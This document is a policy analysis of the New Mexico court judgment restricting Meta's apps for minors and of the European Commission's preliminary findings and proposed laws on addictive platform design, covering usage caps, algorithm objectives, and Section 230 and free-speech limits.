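On causation, the judge relied partly on an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the judge found their approach too restrictive. The estimate adjusted for other influences recorded in a 2023 state survey, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a randomised experiment. It also covers all social media, not just Meta's apps.

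Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, optimise for educational goals, and rely less on the implicit signals it takes from users' behaviour. Its algorithm uses data to get better over time at whatever the company chooses, he said: "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content." The judge accepted that maximising engagement "is not the only way such algorithms can be designed".

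Even so, the judgment caps use without changing the objective. Meta has to limit every New Mexico user under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram combined. That is three hours a day in a 30-day month, compared with two hours a day under the settlement with other states. The judgment doesn't explain the choice of 90 hours. It also doesn't let parents lift the cap, though it does let them override the restriction that hides the number of likes on posts.

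The cap will affect only very heavy users. According to Meta's internal data, the top 1% of teenagers in New Mexico by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. That is at least 145 hours over 30 days, so the cap would cut their use by at least 38%. A teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps would never reach it.

A monthly limit gives teenagers some flexibility, since one long evening with a friend in trouble won't lock them out. But it protects sleep poorly. Someone could use the apps for five hours a night for 18 nights and then have no access for the remaining 12. The judgment separately bans most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, but this doesn't stop teenagers from opening the apps.

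### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico also asked for changes to Meta's algorithms. The court refused them all in paragraph 173 of its judgment, for several reasons given in the preceding paragraphs.

The judge called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A court must be able to tell whether a company has obeyed an order, and a cap of 90 hours makes that easy. An order to put well-being first would leave the parties arguing about what well-being is and how much weight it should have. For similar reasons, the judge refused to appoint a child safety monitor, who would have had to set the standards as well as check whether the company met them.

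The judge also cited interference with the business. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the factory to stop its emissions but not close it or obstruct its production. The judge adopted the comparison and wrote that the state's requests amounted to putting the factory in receivership, where someone else runs it. The comparison works better for factories that can filter their smoke. If engagement ranking itself causes some of the harm, that harm comes from how Meta chooses what to show, and limiting hours of use reduces exposure without making the feed any less harmful.

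The judge also thought the requests would probably violate Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects speech, which can include a publisher's choice of what to show. The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendations because they affect how people see posts, but was willing to restrict notifications and like counts, which have less to do with the posts themselves.

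The judge also considered competition. Only Meta was before the court, and its rivals use the same features. Banning infinite scroll for Meta alone could have damaged the company while sending teenagers elsewhere, so the judge left industry-wide features to legislators and government agencies. Instead of changing its algorithm, Meta has to show teenagers regular screens about risks and safety tools. For new users, the screens also explain how a feed can draw them into a "rabbit hole" and how to reset the feed.

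Earlier in the judgment, the judge had decided that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the state's claim, because the claim concerned the design of its apps and not users' posts. The judge then gave the same law as a reason not to order a different design, which makes the legal reasoning awkward. On this view, a company can be liable for the effects of its ranking even when a court can't order it to change that ranking.

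A case the judge cited shows why this is hard to escape. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed some claims against TikTok to proceed. TikTok's algorithm had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court treated the algorithm's choices as TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, didn't apply. But if a ranking is the company's own expression, the company has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection.

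In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected speech, but it didn't decide whether feeds that respond only to how users behave are also protected. A ranking based purely on engagement might therefore have less protection than one that reflects the company's views about what is good for people. If so, legislators could find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to prescribe a replacement.

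### The constraints that the judge did impose

Despite paragraph 173, the judgment does restrict what Meta's algorithms can recommend. It forbids Meta from recommending any account of a user under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the people whom Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, were teenagers. An algorithm that selects accounts by likely engagement will make such recommendations if these adults engage with teenagers' accounts.

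A ban on certain recommendations removes options from the recommendation system without changing how it scores the rest. It doesn't depend on a theory of well-being, and a single forbidden recommendation is enough to prove a violation. Courts may find such constraints much easier to impose than a new objective, at least for harms they can define precisely.

The judgment also requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years, so the judge was willing to order an improvement in a metric. New Mexico could perhaps have asked for an order that teenagers' late-night use fall by a set percentage, leaving Meta to decide how. This would have answered the complaint about vagueness. It might also have raised fewer free-speech problems, since the order wouldn't have told Meta which posts to show, but it would still have affected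 competition.

The requirements may take longer than five years to expire. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal is over.

### The European Commission's findings

A month before the New Mexico judgment, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked Meta for the kind of change that the judge later refused to order. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said provisionally that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them.

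The Commission found that Meta hadn't properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use, and had disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night. It considered the existing safeguards inadequate because users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, and parents need time and technical skill to use the parental controls.

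The Commission suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendation system "less engagement-oriented". It thus wants both restrictions on use and a change to the objective. In February, it had reached similar preliminary findings about TikTok (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The changes it suggested to TikTok included disabling infinite scroll over time and adding breaks at night, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

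The New Mexico judge's concern about vagueness applies equally to the phrase "less engagement-oriented". Only the relative weights in a ranking formula matter, so the phrase has a definite meaning only if the formula includes something other than engagement or gives some signals less weight relative to others. Even then, launch tests that reward time spent could undo the change. The Commission could make its request easier to check by asking for results, such as a fall in late-night use when the new ranking is A/B tested against the old one.

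European law lets the Commission be less specific at first than a New Mexico judge, who has to set out in advance what Meta must do. Under the Act, Meta has to find measures that work, so the Commission can reject inadequate ones without writing a ranking formula itself. But the Commission will also have to define what it requires if it has to prove that Meta's eventual changes are insufficient.

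Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the decision's legal basis "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with 'addictive' Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026), Meta disputes the findings, saying they don't accurately reflect the steps it has taken to protect teenagers. Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

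The findings on addictive design are still preliminary. The Commission announced further findings against Meta on 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), but these concerned scam advertisements.

### An off switch

The Commission has also proposed laws that would apply to the whole industry, not just to one defendant in court. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, both proposed in autumn 2026, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would replace an existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments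 have yet to take positions on it.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the act's measures is an off switch for addictive features. The switch is less intrusive than a cap because people can still use the app for as long as they want. It is also easier to define than a new objective because a regulator can check whether the switch exists and works. It allows for differences between users, since someone who likes autoplay can leave it on.

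The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports this figure but objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. Few people change such settings, as Meta found with hidden like counts, so an off switch is likely to have a much larger effect if the features are off by default.

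Capping use would not change the company's objective. A user who turns off autoplay has to choose the next video, but the platform can still fill the list of choices with whatever it predicts will keep that person watching.
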